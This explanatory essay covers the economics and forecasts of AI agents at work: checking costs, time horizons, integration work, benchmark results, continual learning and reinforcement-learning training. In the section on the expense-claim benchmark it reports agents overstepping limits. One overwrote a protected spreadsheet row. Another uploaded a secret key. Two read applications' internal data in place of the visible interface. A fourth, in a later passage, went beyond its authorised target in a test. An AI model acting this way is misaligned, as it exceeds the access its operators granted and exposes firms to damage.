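Suppose an analyst paid $60 an hour can write a report in four hours, for $240. An agent charges $10 to write it, and the analyst spends half an hour, or $30, checking the result. If the agent's report fails the check, the analyst writes it from scratch. Using the agent saves money on average if its success rate is above 40/240, or about 17%. At 50%, the average cost is $160, a third less than without the agent, but the analyst still works two and a half hours per report on average, so the agent is assisting the analyst more than automating the work. At 95%, the average cost falls to $52 and the analyst's average time to 42 minutes.

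The result depends mostly on how long checking takes. If the analyst needs three hours to check the report by tracing every figure to its source, the agent must succeed 79% of the time to break even. A program that tests the agent's output can reduce checking time to almost nothing, which helps explain why agents became useful in programming so early.

If failures were independent, the firm could also run the agent again until it succeeded. At a 50% success rate, that takes two attempts on average and costs $80, including the checks. Retrying gets expensive on long tasks. *The Half-Life Tax*, an interactive calculator based on Ord and Hamilton's work, compares an agent's cost per success with a person's, which grows only in proportion to the length of the task. With a constant failure rate, a task three half-lives long needs eight attempts on average, and someone has to check each one. METR's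 repeated runs suggest that even eight attempts is optimistic, since an agent that fails a task once will often keep failing it.

### When nobody notices the mistake

The calculation so far assumes that the analyst spots every bad report. Now suppose that the check catches only four out of five, and that each bad report that slips through costs the firm $2,000. With a 50% success rate, one report in ten goes out wrong. The average cost is

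$40 + 0.4 × $240 + 0.1 × $2,000 = $336,

so the agent that saved a third now costs the firm more than having the analyst write every report. With a 95% success rate, one report in a hundred goes out wrong and the average cost is only $70.

The same numbers show when the firm could stop checking. If checking catches a share *d* of the failures, and a missed failure costs *L*, a check is worth its price as long as

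*v* < (1 − *p*) × *d* × (*L* − *h*).

For these reports, that holds until the agent's success rate reaches about 98%. If a missed mistake costs $20,000, it holds until about 99.8%. Nobody needs to check the agent's work beyond that point, so for costly mistakes the high-reliability horizons matter far more than the 50% horizon. Rabanser and colleagues similarly argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the others may be a good assistant but would be unacceptable as a system working alone.

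The example leaves out human mistakes. METR's March note mentions research suggesting that people fail even trivial tasks once in every 100 to 200 attempts. A fair comparison would count the analyst's errors too, which would lower the standard the agent has to meet. In work where people are often wrong, an agent with a 95% success rate might already be an improvement.

### When longer tasks become reliable

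If the 80% horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, one can calculate when it will reach any given length:

date = start + doubling time × log₂(target / present).

The calculation starts from Mythos Preview's 3.1 hours in March 2026. A working month of 167 hours is about 54 times as long, or 5.75 doublings. The table uses the three doubling times from METR's data and later estimates.

| 80% horizon for software tasks | Doubling every 89 days | Every 4 months | Every 196 days |
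| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A working week (40 hours) | February 2027 | June 2027 | March 2028 |
| A working month (167 hours) | August 2027 | February 2028 | April 2029 |
| A working year (2,000 hours) | June 2028 | April 2029 | March 2031 |

METR estimated these rates mainly for 50% horizons, but in its original data the 80% horizon doubled every 213 days and the 50% horizon every 212. The 80% horizon has since grown faster, from 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 186 minutes for Mythos Preview about thirteen months later. That is a doubling roughly every three and a half months, though METR changed its tasks in between.

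Errors in the starting point affect the dates less than the choice of doubling time does. If Mythos Preview's true 80% horizon was twice the measured one, as some of METR's alternative curves would allow, every date moves earlier by one doubling time. The choice of doubling time moves the date for a working month by twenty months. *METR Time Horizons* forecasts that the pace will slow in 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement learning will already take up a sizeable share of spending on computing power and can't keep growing as quickly. If that happens, the right-hand column is the better guide to the later dates.

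Requiring 99% reliability makes the dates considerably later. On METR's curve, Mythos Preview's 99% horizon is about a forty-fifth of its 80% horizon, a gap of five and a half doublings. If the shape of the curve stays the same, agents would do month-long software tasks with 99% reliability in about December 2028 on the fastest doubling time, December 2029 on the middle one, and early 2032 on the slowest. All of these dates would be later on Hamilton's curve.

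All of these dates are for software tasks with clear goals that a program can score. METR found that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which an agent operates a computer by looking at the screen than for software tasks. If that gap is still as wide and horizons for screen-based tasks double every four months, this work is about two years behind software. Agents would then complete month-long tasks of this kind 80% of the time between late 2029 and mid-2030.

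## Fitting models into real jobs

An agent reliable enough to process invoices still can't process any until someone connects it to the firm's accounts. In *Scale, schlep, and systems*, published on Planned Obsolescence when GPT-4 was new, Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper call this work "schlep". It includes giving a model tools, adding steps that check its facts, and a lot of ordinary software engineering. They compare the model to an engine and the finished product to a car. One of their examples is ChatGPT, which reached 100 million users within a few months, although it used the same basic technology as InstructGPT, an earlier system that few people outside research had tried.

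A capable model can go unused for years if nobody does the tedious work of fitting it into a job. Without that work, the model can also look less capable than it is, because every test of an agent depends on its harness, the software someone has to build so that the model can use tools and take actions.

### What an agent needs to file an expense claim

*OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026), a benchmark of work on an ordinary desktop computer, includes a task in which an AI agent files an expense claim. The agent has to read the guidelines, find the receipts in an email account, match them to bank charges and enter everything in an old-fashioned web portal. The employee's details are in an earlier claim. While the agent is working, a new email arrives that changes the claim, and the agent can resolve one inconsistency only by asking the user.

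In a real firm, somebody would have to provide the following before an agent could do this.

| What the agent needs | What it consists of | Who usually provides it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Control of ordinary software | Screenshots, clicks and keystrokes, or a direct connection between programs | The model's developer and the makers of the software |
| Access | An account, with limits on what the agent may read, change and send | The firm's IT and security staff |
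| Context | The rules, records and messages that bear on the task | Harness developers, and the employees who keep the records |
| Checks | Tests of the result before it goes out | Programmers if software can test the work, otherwise experienced staff |
| Handover | A way to ask questions, get approval and pass on unfinished work | Product designers and managers |

Agents can struggle to control software when the screen changes faster than they react. In a travel-booking task, a pop-up kept moving across the page, and agents clicked where its close button had been in the last screenshot. Bypassing the screen can also cause errors. GPT-5.5 overwrote a protected row when it edited a spreadsheet's underlying file directly.

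Agents need enough permissions to avoid getting stuck, but too many can let them do damage. One agent uploaded a project to a code-hosting site without removing a secret key from the files. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 also bypassed the visible interface in about a third of the tasks, for example by using the browser to read an application's internal data. IT departments that learn of this will probably give agents less access.

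Agents often lost track of context they needed, even within a single task. In a purchasing task, chat messages changed the budget and supplier rules while the agent was working, but it kept using the old information. Agents also rarely checked their work, and less than 7% of their activity went to recovering from and repairing mistakes. Handovers failed when agents didn't ask for help. In one task, an application lacked financial evidence, and the weaker agents submitted it incomplete instead of asking the user for the documents.

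### Finished tasks and partial credit

The benchmark has 108 tasks, and the median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. Each task has 27 checkpoints on average, so an agent can earn partial credit.

| Agent, mid-2026 | Tasks fully completed | Average partial score | Cost per task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | $72 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | $34 |
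| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | $26 |

The partial scores would give an employer far too favourable an impression of the models. Assuming the tasks Opus 4.8 completed earned full marks, its unfinished tasks earned only about 43% on average. A higher partial score also doesn't guarantee more finished work, since GPT-5.5 earned slightly more partial credit than Opus 4.7 but completed fewer tasks.

Using the agents would also lose money at these prices. A person paid $60 an hour, like the analyst in the earlier example, would do the median task for about $96. An attempt with a 20.6% chance of success is worth at most $20, even if checking it costs nothing, but an attempt by Opus 4.8 cost $72. Cheaper settings exist, but they complete fewer tasks.

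GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20–24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, and none that take longer than 163 minutes. Even among tasks a person can do in under half an hour, only 11% were easy for agents, partly because some depend on quick reactions or on looking closely at an image. Opus 4.8 scores 83.5% on the original OSWorld, but the median task there takes a person about two minutes, so that score alone doesn't show that agents can operate a computer as well as an office worker.

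Later models have done better, at least on partial credit. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives that model a partial score of 72.6% on an offline set of the tasks. That score doesn't show how many tasks Astra finished. The score to compare it with is Opus 4.8's 54.8%, though only loosely, because the task sets differ.

### The same model with a better harness

Some poor results have much simpler causes. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games in which the agent has to work out the rules and the goal. Its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, which treats all developers' models alike, and 99.9% on a harness that uses OpenAI's own system for managing context. The higher score also cost less, at about $19,000 instead of $26,000.

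OpenAI had found the likely reason in July, while investigating why its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly at these games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record of the game exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages.

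OpenAI changed both settings. Its harness kept the reasoning and, when the record got too long, summarised it instead of cutting it (compaction). Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while producing a sixth as much output. OpenAI has an interest in showing that its models are better than their scores, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra support OpenAI's explanation.

Astra scored 96.7% on the OpenAI-style harness even with its reasoning effort set to none, but 62.7% on the Standard harness at maximum effort. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes this difference and acknowledges that the outlet had itself compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness. The fair comparison, 62.7% with 7.8%, still shows a very large improvement, but about 40% of the apparent gain came from the harness.

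A low benchmark score can be weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, especially if the harness discards information the model needs. Fixing this took only two settings, which is very little integration work. But the games have fixed rules and clear goals, and everything the agent needs is on the screen. In a real job, an agent may not have been told which of two conflicting invoices is correct, and compaction can't supply that information.

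### How the remaining steps limit the gain

Even a well-connected agent speeds up a job only as much as the rest of the job allows. Suppose AI makes a share *f* of the work *s* times faster, and people do the rest at their old speed. If the whole job used to take one unit of time, it now takes (1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*, so the speed-up is

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*).

The part of a job that AI doesn't speed up limits how much faster the whole job can get, which computer scientists know as Amdahl's law. If AI does 80% of a job ten times faster, the job takes 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28 of the old time, which makes it about 3.6 times faster. The 20% that people still do then takes up 71% of the new total. Even if AI did its share instantly, the whole job would be only five times faster.

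Making the AI faster therefore helps less than extending it to more of the job. Going from ten times faster to a hundred times faster on the same 80% raises the overall speed-up from 3.6 to 4.8. Staying at ten times faster but covering 90% of the job raises it to 5.3. If a person needs a tenth of the job's original time to check the AI's work, the speed-up in the first example falls from 3.6 to 2.6.

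The gain can shrink at several stages of software development. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted AI tools with a similarly active one from a year earlier. The table gives their estimates for developers who use all three kinds of tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

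| Measure of output | Level after adopting AI tools |
| --- | --- |
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as high |
| Commits (saved bundles of related changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (packaged versions of the software) | 1.3 times |

To explain the pattern, the economists use a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. If the previous stage's output rises by a factor *A* and human effort stays the same, the output of the next stage rises by a factor of

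[*θA*^*ρ* + (1 − *θ*)]^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*.

Here *θ* measures how strongly the stage depends on the previous one, and *σ* measures how easily more input from the previous stage can replace human effort. Their results fit a *σ* of 0.25, which means that more input can hardly replace effort, and makes *ρ* equal to −3. With a *θ* of 0.8, even an unlimited supply of code would multiply the next stage's output by only 0.2^(−1/3), or about 1.7. Amdahl's law allows a factor of five for the similar-looking job above because, unlike this formula, it assumes that people spend the time they save on the remaining steps.

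The figure for releases may understate the benefit, since a release with twice as many new features still counts as one. But Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large app marketplaces and found that the number of new apps had risen overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months hadn't risen in any marketplace. Either many of the additional apps were poor or users hadn't found them yet. The data don't cover software that firms write for their own use.

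*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied one software company from the inside. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, developers were submitting 2.09 times as many pull requests as before. The main estimate of AI's contribution, which removes changes that affected everyone at the company, was a 1.46-fold increase. The size of the effect is uncertain because some stricter statistical methods gave smaller estimates and developers chose when to start using the tools.

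Pull requests across the company rose to 3.1 times their earlier number, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level. The company coped largely by automating review. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of pull requests on which a person wrote a review comment fell from 39% to 21%. Developers didn't have to undo a larger proportion of changes later, which is encouraging, but that measure misses defects that nobody has found yet.

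Conditions at the company were unusually favorable to AI tools because it set no limits on their use. Its spending on them per pull request rose more than tenfold. Even so, the gain was concentrated in code projects started since 2022, where adopting AI raised output by about 44%. In older projects, the estimated gain was 12%, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Many large employers depend on old systems, so their initial gains may be closer to the lower figure.

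### Half a million lines in eleven days

When software can check the work, people can have much less to do. Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, has over 22 million downloads a month. In May 2026, its creator, Jarred Sumner, used Claude to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into another, Rust. Sumner (2026) says in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that this took 11 days and that he monitored the agents for most of that time. He estimates that a small team of engineers would have needed a year.

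Sumner began by spending about three hours with Claude working out how patterns in one language should map onto the other, and tested the process on three files. Then up to 64 copies of Claude worked in parallel on all 1,448 files. Two more copies checked each change for bugs and were told to assume the code was wrong. The first attempt went badly within about two minutes because the agents ran commands that disrupted each other's work, and Sumner had to ban those commands.

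The translation took about two days, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, but none of the code compiled. The agents spent about another 12 hours fixing roughly 1,600 compiler errors, then worked on getting Bun's tests to pass. The new version seems to have worked well enough to be used. In July, Willison (2026) found the names of Bun's Rust files in the copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, on his computer, and concluded that the new version was running on millions of devices.

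Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, who had early access to a new model, so his account is not neutral. Still, no human team could have done this in 11 days, and the reasons it worked are fairly clear. The old program already defined what the new one should do. Bun's tests contain about a million individual checks, and they work whatever language Bun is written in. Sumner also knew the code well and could accept the result without asking a client.

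Few office jobs have anything like this. An accountant can't run a million automatic checks on an audit, and a marketing team has no finished campaign to copy. The Bun project is good evidence that AI can automate very large pieces of well-specified work, but weak evidence about work in which people first have to find out what the client wants.

### The gap between exposure and use

Most work still involves no AI. Rai reports JP Morgan's figure that about 6% of US work hours are AI-assisted, although nearly two-thirds of tasks are theoretically exposed to AI. The figures aren't directly comparable, because one is a share of hours and the other a share of tasks. Exposed tasks also include many that AI would only speed up, so the gap doesn't show that AI use could grow tenfold with today's models. The 6% could leave out successful automation, because a task that no longer takes anyone's time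 isn't counted in work hours.

Much of the exposure also depends on additional software that may not exist yet. On the broadest measure in the 2023 study by Eloundou and colleagues, about two-thirds of the exposure came from tasks that a language model could speed up only with such software.

Other tasks are hard to separate from the rest of the job, as Chicago Booth Review reports from *Messy Jobs*, a book by the economists Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu. Sensible employees won't hand a task to an agent, however capable it is, if explaining the task and checking the result takes longer than doing the task themselves.

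### Will stronger models do this work themselves?

Models have already taken over some of the schlep, the tedious work of making them useful in practice. Cotra and Piper gave the example of a simple improvement, prompting a model to reason step by step, which helped larger models more than smaller ones. Developers have since trained models to do this without a special prompt. Similarly, Astra scored 62.7% on the harness where Sol had scored 7.8%, partly by writing itself unusually precise notes in a shorthand it had made up. A stronger model can evidently make up for many of a poor harness's shortcomings.

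Models can also build some of the harness. When ARC Prize let Astra run code, Astra wrote its own tools for each game, including route planners and programs that checked its predictions. In the Bun project, Claude rewrote the workflows that controlled the other agents, though Sumner had to notice the problems and ask for the changes. Agents have improved fastest at programming, which includes connecting programs and writing tests, so the technical part of schlep will probably shrink quickly.

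Access is different, because the obstacle is often a person's decision. An agent can write the software that connects it to a payroll system, but someone at the firm has to allow the connection and take responsibility for what happens. An agent that connects without permission creates a security problem. OpenAI says that in one of its tests, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, and Astra never did. If Astra's result held up in ordinary offices, firms could grant access more freely. But OpenAI designed the test itself, around one recent incident, and a firm's security staff will want independent evidence.

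Agents will also lack some context until people write it down or the agents learn to ask for it. A stronger model may be better at detecting a missing approval, but it can't read an agreement that two managers made in conversation and didn't write down.

Schlep is therefore a fairly small source of delay in capability forecasts, since developers can improve a harness in weeks and models increasingly help. It matters much more for forecasts about use. The company that He and colleagues studied took ten months to double its pull requests, even though its work was in the occupation best suited to AI and it had no limit on spending. Suleyman forecast that AI would fully automate most professional tasks by August 2027. If other firms also needed ten months, agents able to do those tasks would have to be on sale by October 2026.

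## Remembering and learning on the job

An agent connected to a firm's accounts can read whatever people there have written down. A new employee can do that too, but she also gets better at the job. By her third month in the accounts department, she knows which supplier bills freight separately, why the finance director moved software licences to another account in January, and which odd invoices he wants to hear about. After three months in the same job, an agent still has the weights (the numbers set during training) that its developer shipped. It can use the corrections it has received only if its input includes a record of them.

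Researchers call the missing ability continual learning, the ability to keep improving from experience after deployment. If agents need it to do whole jobs, rising benchmark scores won't be enough for the forecasts for 2027 to 2030 to come true.

### Patel's saxophone students

The best-known argument that agents do need to learn on the job comes from the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2025). By June 2025 he had probably spent over a hundred hours building small tools to tidy up transcripts, pick clips to post and help him write essays. Models should be good at short tasks that take in text and produce text, but he rated them five out of ten. It bothered him more that they didn't improve. His human editors had become very good by noticing small things and thinking about what his audience liked, but he had no way to give a model that kind of feedback so that it lasted.

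Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by letting each student try only once. When a student makes a mistake, the teacher sends her away and writes instructions for the next one, who has never played either. No student will play well on the first attempt, however good the instructions get. He estimated that if AI progress stopped, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear, even if developers collected more data on office tasks. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does.

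His view has hardly changed since. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) expected developers to release early versions of continual learning in 2026, but thought human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years. He described a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. When an AI researcher told her that training a model for that would be easy, Patel replied that human workers are valuable because nobody has to build a training pipeline for every small part of their jobs. By February 2026 he rated models seven out of ten at picking clips, but he still hired people to do it. In August, Patel (2026) repeated the saxophone example in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* and gave no new date.

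The analogy fits physical skills, which nobody learns by reading about them, better than it fits the work of an accounts clerk, who mostly needs to learn facts and rules that fit in a sentence. Models also learn from the text they are given during a session. Patel found that after he rewrote a bad paragraph and showed it to the model, its next suggestions were good. The improvement was lost when the session ended, so a lot depends on how much of it the available remedies can carry over to later sessions.

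### Remedies that leave the weights alone

The simplest remedy is to keep everything in the model's context, the text it can take into account at once. This loses nothing until the context is full. Several models accept a million or more tokens (words or pieces of words). If the accounts agent handles 60 invoices a day, and each invoice with its emails takes up 1,500 tokens, it would fill a million tokens in about eleven working days. Three months of work would need more than five million.

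Amodei told Patel (2026) in a February interview that nothing prevents longer contexts and that the remaining problems are engineering problems. Patel objected that context lengths had stayed in roughly the same range for about two years, and that people report worse results with very long contexts.

Summaries save space by dropping detail, sometimes including details that matter. Patel found that Claude Code would often undo a hard-won improvement to his software after summarising the session, because the summary left out the reason for it. The accounts agent could make the same mistake with the software licences. If its summary records the new account but not the director's reason, the agent may later take the entry for an error and change it back.

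Written notes in a searchable store can hold years of work, staff can read and correct them, and they can be kept when the model is replaced. But the agent has to find the right note when it needs it, and it may apply a note where it doesn't belong. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent whose rule for fixing one type of bug later appears in its instructions for other types. In accounting, an agent could similarly apply a rule about one supplier's freight charges to every supplier.

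### Why new training can overwrite old skills

Further training puts knowledge into the model's weights, so the model no longer has to look it up. But the model uses the same weights for many skills. For example, suppose a toy model has two weights, both equal to 1, and it multiplies each of its two inputs by the corresponding weight and adds the results. For the input (1, 1), it correctly gives 2. If it is then trained to give 3 for the input (1, 0), only the first weight affects that answer, so training raises that weight from 1 to 3. The model then gives 4 instead of 2 for the old input.

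Weights of 3 and −1 would give the right answer to both examples. Training on both together reaches these weights, but training on the new example alone does not, because it leaves the second weight unchanged. Researchers call the loss of old skills catastrophic forgetting, and a standard defence is to mix old examples into new training. *CLaaS* (2026) applies this to agents at work by replaying their past experience during each update. The paper also cites evidence that larger language models forget more.

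A firm can replay its own old invoices when it trains a model, but it usually doesn't have the developer's training data, so it can't rehearse most of what the model might forget. Some researchers have the model generate its own practice material instead.

Another defence against forgetting is to leave the original weights unchanged and train a small set of new ones, called an adapter. A model trained this way forgets less than a fully retrained one but also learns less, according to research reviewed in *Learning through Discernment* (2026). Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* compares adapters to sticky notes in a cookbook, which work for small changes but won't turn the book into a motorcycle manual.

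Adapters also need less computing power to run. Patel estimates that a model like DeepSeek V3 uses its chips efficiently only if it generates more than 2,400 texts at once with the same weights. A large company could generate that many at once with its own version of the model, but a single user with fully personalised weights might need over a hundred times as much computing power per answer.

Updating the weights continually during use is the remedy closest to what Patel wants, but it has the least evidence behind it. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) reports that a model taught four tasks in sequence retained only 31% of its recall of the first after learning the fourth. The method limits every weight change so that the model's distributed file stays the same. Each update could use only about 82.5% as much room for change as the one before, so twelve updates would use up 90% of the total. Some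 of the forgetting may therefore be specific to this method.

Forgetting also isn't always complete. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) added facts to models one at a time. Even when a model stopped giving the right answer, training had sometimes left a trace in the probabilities it assigned. A short refresher might recover some of those facts, but until then the model would still give the employer wrong answers.

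Continual learning in the weights can already work well when the job is narrow. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) tested it on five years of data from Bosch. The models predict which machines need maintenance, and they must handle new products without forgetting old ones. Across 25 product configurations, continual learning reduced cost-related measures by more than 40% compared with alternatives such as ordinary retraining. But these were prediction models, not language models, and it is much easier to record whether a machine needed maintenance than whether a finance director would have wanted to hear about an invoice.

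### Products and prototypes

Several products offer some of these remedies. Chat assistants that seem to remember a user look up stored notes, and Google lets business customers train adapters for its Gemini models. Trajectory, a start-up with 18 employees, automates retraining. A customer connects an openly available model to its work applications, and the platform collects feedback on the results and retrains the model. Inc. Russia reports that the AI companies Harvey and Rogo use the platform for contract analysis and business valuation. Investors have valued Trajectory at $300 million, which suggests that they expect demand but does not measure how much the models improve.

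The more ambitious designs are still at the research stage. Google's Titans adds a small memory module whose weights change when the input is unexpected, while the main model stays the same. Google's Nested Learning has some layers that learn fast and others that learn slowly, so that new information doesn't immediately overwrite old. Its test model had at most 1.3 billion weights, compared with an estimated trillion in Gemini 3 Pro, and the tests didn't cover learning new skills in real settings. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that such designs probably just make a model "forget a little bit less". *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues more optimistically that models that learn by updating their weights may be closer than most people assume.

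Developers were more hopeful too. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that 2026 would be the year continual learning "gets solved in a satisfying way". With the year almost over, his prediction looks wrong. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (October 2026) states that current agents cannot reliably improve from experience over long deployments.

### Do agents get better with practice?

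To measure learning, one has to separate it from the ability an agent had at the start. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, did this by running each agent twice on the same series of problems, once with its memory and once starting afresh on every problem. Their measure is

gain = (score with memory − score without) / (maximum score − score without).

An agent that scores 40 out of 100 without memory and 55 with it has a gain of 25%.

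One of the six series consists of 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The tables have cryptic names, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. An agent can run up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher if it uses fewer. Halfway through the series, the database changes, so some of what the agent has learned is no longer true.

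The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the full history in its context, gained 25.4% across all six series. The same model gained 18.2% when it kept a notepad instead. ACE, a more elaborate system that maintains a playbook of lessons, gained 8.6% and cost the most to run. Agents often kept mistaken early assumptions even after feedback showed that their answers were wrong. So agents learn from experience, but they miss most of the available improvement, and current memory systems do worse than keeping the full history in context, which isn't possible for an agent in its third month of work.

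*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) is closer to office work. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 tasks for 89 job roles. Each task has five assignments that build on one another, and the agent has to pass one to reach the next. Its weights stay fixed, but it can keep notes and skills from one task to the next. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, completed 47.7% of the assignments and all five in 23.3% of the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 33.2% of the assignments.

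These scores show little sign of learning. An agent with the same 76% chance of passing every assignment it reached would complete about 47% of all assignments and finish about 25% of the tasks, which almost exactly matches the actual results. Later assignments may be harder, though, which would hide some improvement. Detailed feedback after a failure, with one chance to revise, raised the completion rate by a median of 5.3 percentage points. Some of that small gain must come from fixing the failed assignment rather than from doing better on later ones.

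Five assignments or forty questions also provide much less experience than three months in an office. *Learning on the Job* (2026) points out that earlier experiments of this kind, which kept the model's weights fixed, reported success on single attempts and didn't test whether agents had become more reliable over repeated ones.

### The agent's third month in accounts

The accounts agent would need several of the remedies at once, because its knowledge comes in different forms.

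| What the agent has to know | What could carry it | How that could fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Where it stopped in this morning's reconciliation | Context | The context fills up |
| Why the director moved the software licences | A dated note that includes the reason | A summary drops the reason |
| That one supplier bills freight separately | A searchable record for that supplier | The agent doesn't look, or applies the rule to others |
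| How the firm codes invoices, from 40,000 past examples | An adapter trained on them | The firm changes its codes |
| Which odd invoices the director wants to hear about | Notes and examples in part, perhaps weight updates during use | Corrections are few and hard to put into words |

The task in the last row is the accounts work most like playing the saxophone. The director might comment on thirty invoices in three months, often saying only "you could have just paid this". A good employee infers a general rule from those comments. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who replied to Patel's 2025 essay, thinks current models could also learn this way, through reinforcement learning, but that they learn less than people do from each correction and are worse at judging their own work. He sees both as differences of degree that are shrinking.

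### Whether better models and good notes are enough

Many people think agents don't need to learn the way humans do. *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that context and good memory can replace weight updates for most practical purposes. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, quoted in Transformer, expects further scaling to produce something indistinguishable from human learning. Amodei told Patel that broad training and a million tokens of context may get AI most of the way. He also said that customers who use Claude for coding rarely complain that it hasn't worked at the company for a year.

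Patel answered that programming is unusual because the code serves as memory. Amodei replied that reading the code gave the model everything a new programmer would take months to learn. Both points seem right, so the remaining disagreement is about how much of a job's knowledge is written down. By that standard, accounting is closer to programming than to video editing, since the ledger records nearly every past decision.

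Progress so far supports Amodei's view. The best score on APEX-Agents roughly tripled in eight months without the agents needing to learn on the job. New models have clearly improved office work more than any memory system has. A firm can also give good notes to each new model, whereas it has to retrain an adapter for each one.

But the argument gets weaker as models get better. In 2025 Greenblatt observed that coding agents couldn't match a person given three hours, so their inability to learn over months was hardly what held them back. Time horizons have since grown well past three hours, but METR measures them against people who are new to the work. As agents get better at what a capable newcomer can do, more of the remaining gap between them and experienced workers will come from knowledge that newcomers lack.

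Notes and frequent new models will therefore probably be enough for most separate tasks in an accounts department, so the lack of continual learning is a weak reason to doubt forecasts about tasks. It is a better reason to doubt forecasts that AI will replace whole occupations by 2028, especially where people's preferences matter more than written rules. Forecasts of when AI will learn continually differ by several years. In February 2026, Amodei saw a good chance of it happening within one or two years. Kokotajlo, replying to Patel in 2025, gave even odds that it would happen by the end of 2028, because he expected AI to speed up the research. Patel finds it implausible that an AI that can't learn as children do would discover how to make AI learn that way.

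A six-month test could settle much of this. Researchers would place two identical agents in each of fifty accounts departments, alongside newly hired people. One agent would keep its memory in whatever form its developer chose, and the other would start afresh every morning. The obstacle would be gone if the agent with memory steadily widened its lead over the other and, by the sixth month, handled the firm's peculiarities as well as the new employee did. It would also have to drop old rules promptly when the firm changed them, and still do everything it could do on its first day. The researchers could then give its notes to a model that had never worked there. If that model did just as well, notes would have been enough.

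## Training models for work that is hard to grade

As long as agents learn so little on the job, developers have to teach them most of an occupation before release. Reinforcement learning works well for programming and mathematics, but it needs a score for every attempt. A program can score code by running it, and a mathematical answer by comparing it with the known one. No program can score a legal memo in these ways. Most forecasts that AI will automate office work by 2030 assume that developers will find a way around this problem.

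### One round of training

In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) describe one training run in unusual detail. They work for Surge AI, which sells training data, so they have an interest in showing that such training works. They trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an openly available model, on 1,700 expert-written tasks. In a typical task, the model gets a real software project and a request to change it. Hidden tests check whether the change works, and other tests check that the rest of the software still works.

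Each round uses 16 tasks, and the model attempts each one eight times. An attempt's score *R* is the share of the requested behaviour that passes its tests, but an attempt that breaks anything that used to work scores zero. The training software then compares each attempt with the others at the same task:

advantage = (*R* − mean of the eight scores) / (standard deviation of the eight scores).

Suppose the eight attempts score 0, 0.25, 0.25, 0.5, 0.5, 0.75, 0.75 and 1. The perfect attempt has an advantage of about +1.6, the worst has about −1.6, and the two that scored 0.5 have zero. The software then adjusts the model's weights to make the text of the above-average attempts more likely and the text of the below-average ones less likely. The next round starts with 16 new tasks.

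The model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, rose from 67.4% to 82.0% after 108 rounds and nearly 14,000 attempts. In another test, it completed five of 20 very large software projects, up from one.

When a model is trained by comparing the scores of eight attempts at the same task, it learns nothing from the task if all eight scores are the same. With pass-or-fail grading, a model with a 10% chance of success on each attempt would fail all eight 43% of the time. Partial credit avoids many of these ties, but it requires a task that divides into parts a grader can check separately.

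The model must also be able to repeat the task easily, many times, from the same starting point. Patel calls this "grindability" in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. A developer can give a thousand agents identical copies of a software project, but can't send a thousand agents through Amazon's checkout, because Amazon would block them. He thinks this helps explain why AI has improved more slowly at operating ordinary software than at coding, even though it is easy to check whether an order went through.

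### A legal memo and a sales plan

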